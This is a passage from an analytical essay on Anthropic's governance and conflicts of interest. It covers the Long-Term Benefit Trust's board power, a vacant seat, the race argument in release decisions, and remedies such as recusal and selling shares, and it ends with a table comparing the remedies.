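Evaluators can only report, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have actual power because its trustees, who own no shares, elect four of the seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and can elect the other three directors.

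A single resignation can end a four-to-three majority. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have prevented the even split by filling the seat.

Under the rules for the public company, the trust does not fully control one of its four board seats, according to 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust picks a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees vote on it instead. In a serious dispute, employees with a large financial interest could therefore decide who holds the seat that gives the trust its majority.

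Outsiders doubt that the trust will restrain the company much, even if the founders and shareholders never use their power to dissolve it. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes a former employee who didn't believe the trust "has any meaningful power". He also quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who thinks Anthropic's need for money will be the real constraint on both the trust and the founders.

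The trust may be most useful for reviewing one argument for releasing a risky model. Under version 3 of the scaling policy, Anthropic can go ahead partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the danger rivals already pose. This is the race argument applied to a single release, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it. Williams and Freund report that in such cases both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trustees would be a better check if they published their reasons, particularly when they approved a report.

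### Recusal and selling shares

Removing the conflict of interest may be simpler. Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar experiments, argues in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the conflicts themselves are the real problem and that institutions should try harder to eliminate them, not just disclose them.

Recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, works when a few people are conflicted and others can take their place. Judges do it routinely. At Anthropic it would remove nearly everyone who understands the models, because employees generally own shares. The company could still use it for particular judgments, such as whether a model has reached a danger threshold, by leaving them to outsiders or to staff whose pay doesn't depend on the share price.

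Selling shares reduces a person's financial interest in a decision while still letting them take part in it. If a delay would cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, a founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $1 billion. If the founder had already sold nine-tenths of the stock and put the money in a broad fund, the loss would be $100 million, plus whatever the fund lost. That is still a large sum, but someone with $18 billion elsewhere might hardly notice it. Promising the shares to charity would help less, because the founder could see every rise in the price as more money for good causes.

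Founders would give up a great deal by selling their shares early, and investors might take a large sale as a bad sign. Selling also doesn't remove the motives of reputation and loyalty, so an employee without shares could still favor the company, as Spamann's law students favored their assigned side. The case for selling is strongest for the few people who decide about releases and pauses, since each of them has a large stake and a lot of power.

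### Where each remedy acts

Bias can affect how people gather evidence, weigh it, state a conclusion and act on it. Most of these remedies address only one or two of those stages, so a laboratory that relies on a single remedy usually leaves the other stages unprotected.

| Remedy | Stage | Evidence that it works | Cost to the organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Stating | Mixed; it can increase bias | Almost none |
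| Considering the opposite | Weighing | Good, but from experiments with students | Minutes |
| Listing weaknesses in one's own case | Gathering and weighing | Large effect in one small experiment | Minutes |
| Accountability to an audience with unknown views | Gathering and weighing | Good if people expect it before they form an opinion | Staff time, some secrecy |
| Binding commitment | Acting | Anthropic's held while it was cheap | High, if the company can't revise it |
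| Embedded evaluators | Gathering and stating | They have found real problems but can't stop anything | Money, secrecy, embarrassment |
| Trustees without shares | Acting | Little so far | Some control |
| Recusal | Weighing and acting | Little in AI; impractical for most staff | Loss of expertise |
| Selling shares | Weighing and acting | Little direct evidence; leaves reputation and loyalty | Very high for founders |
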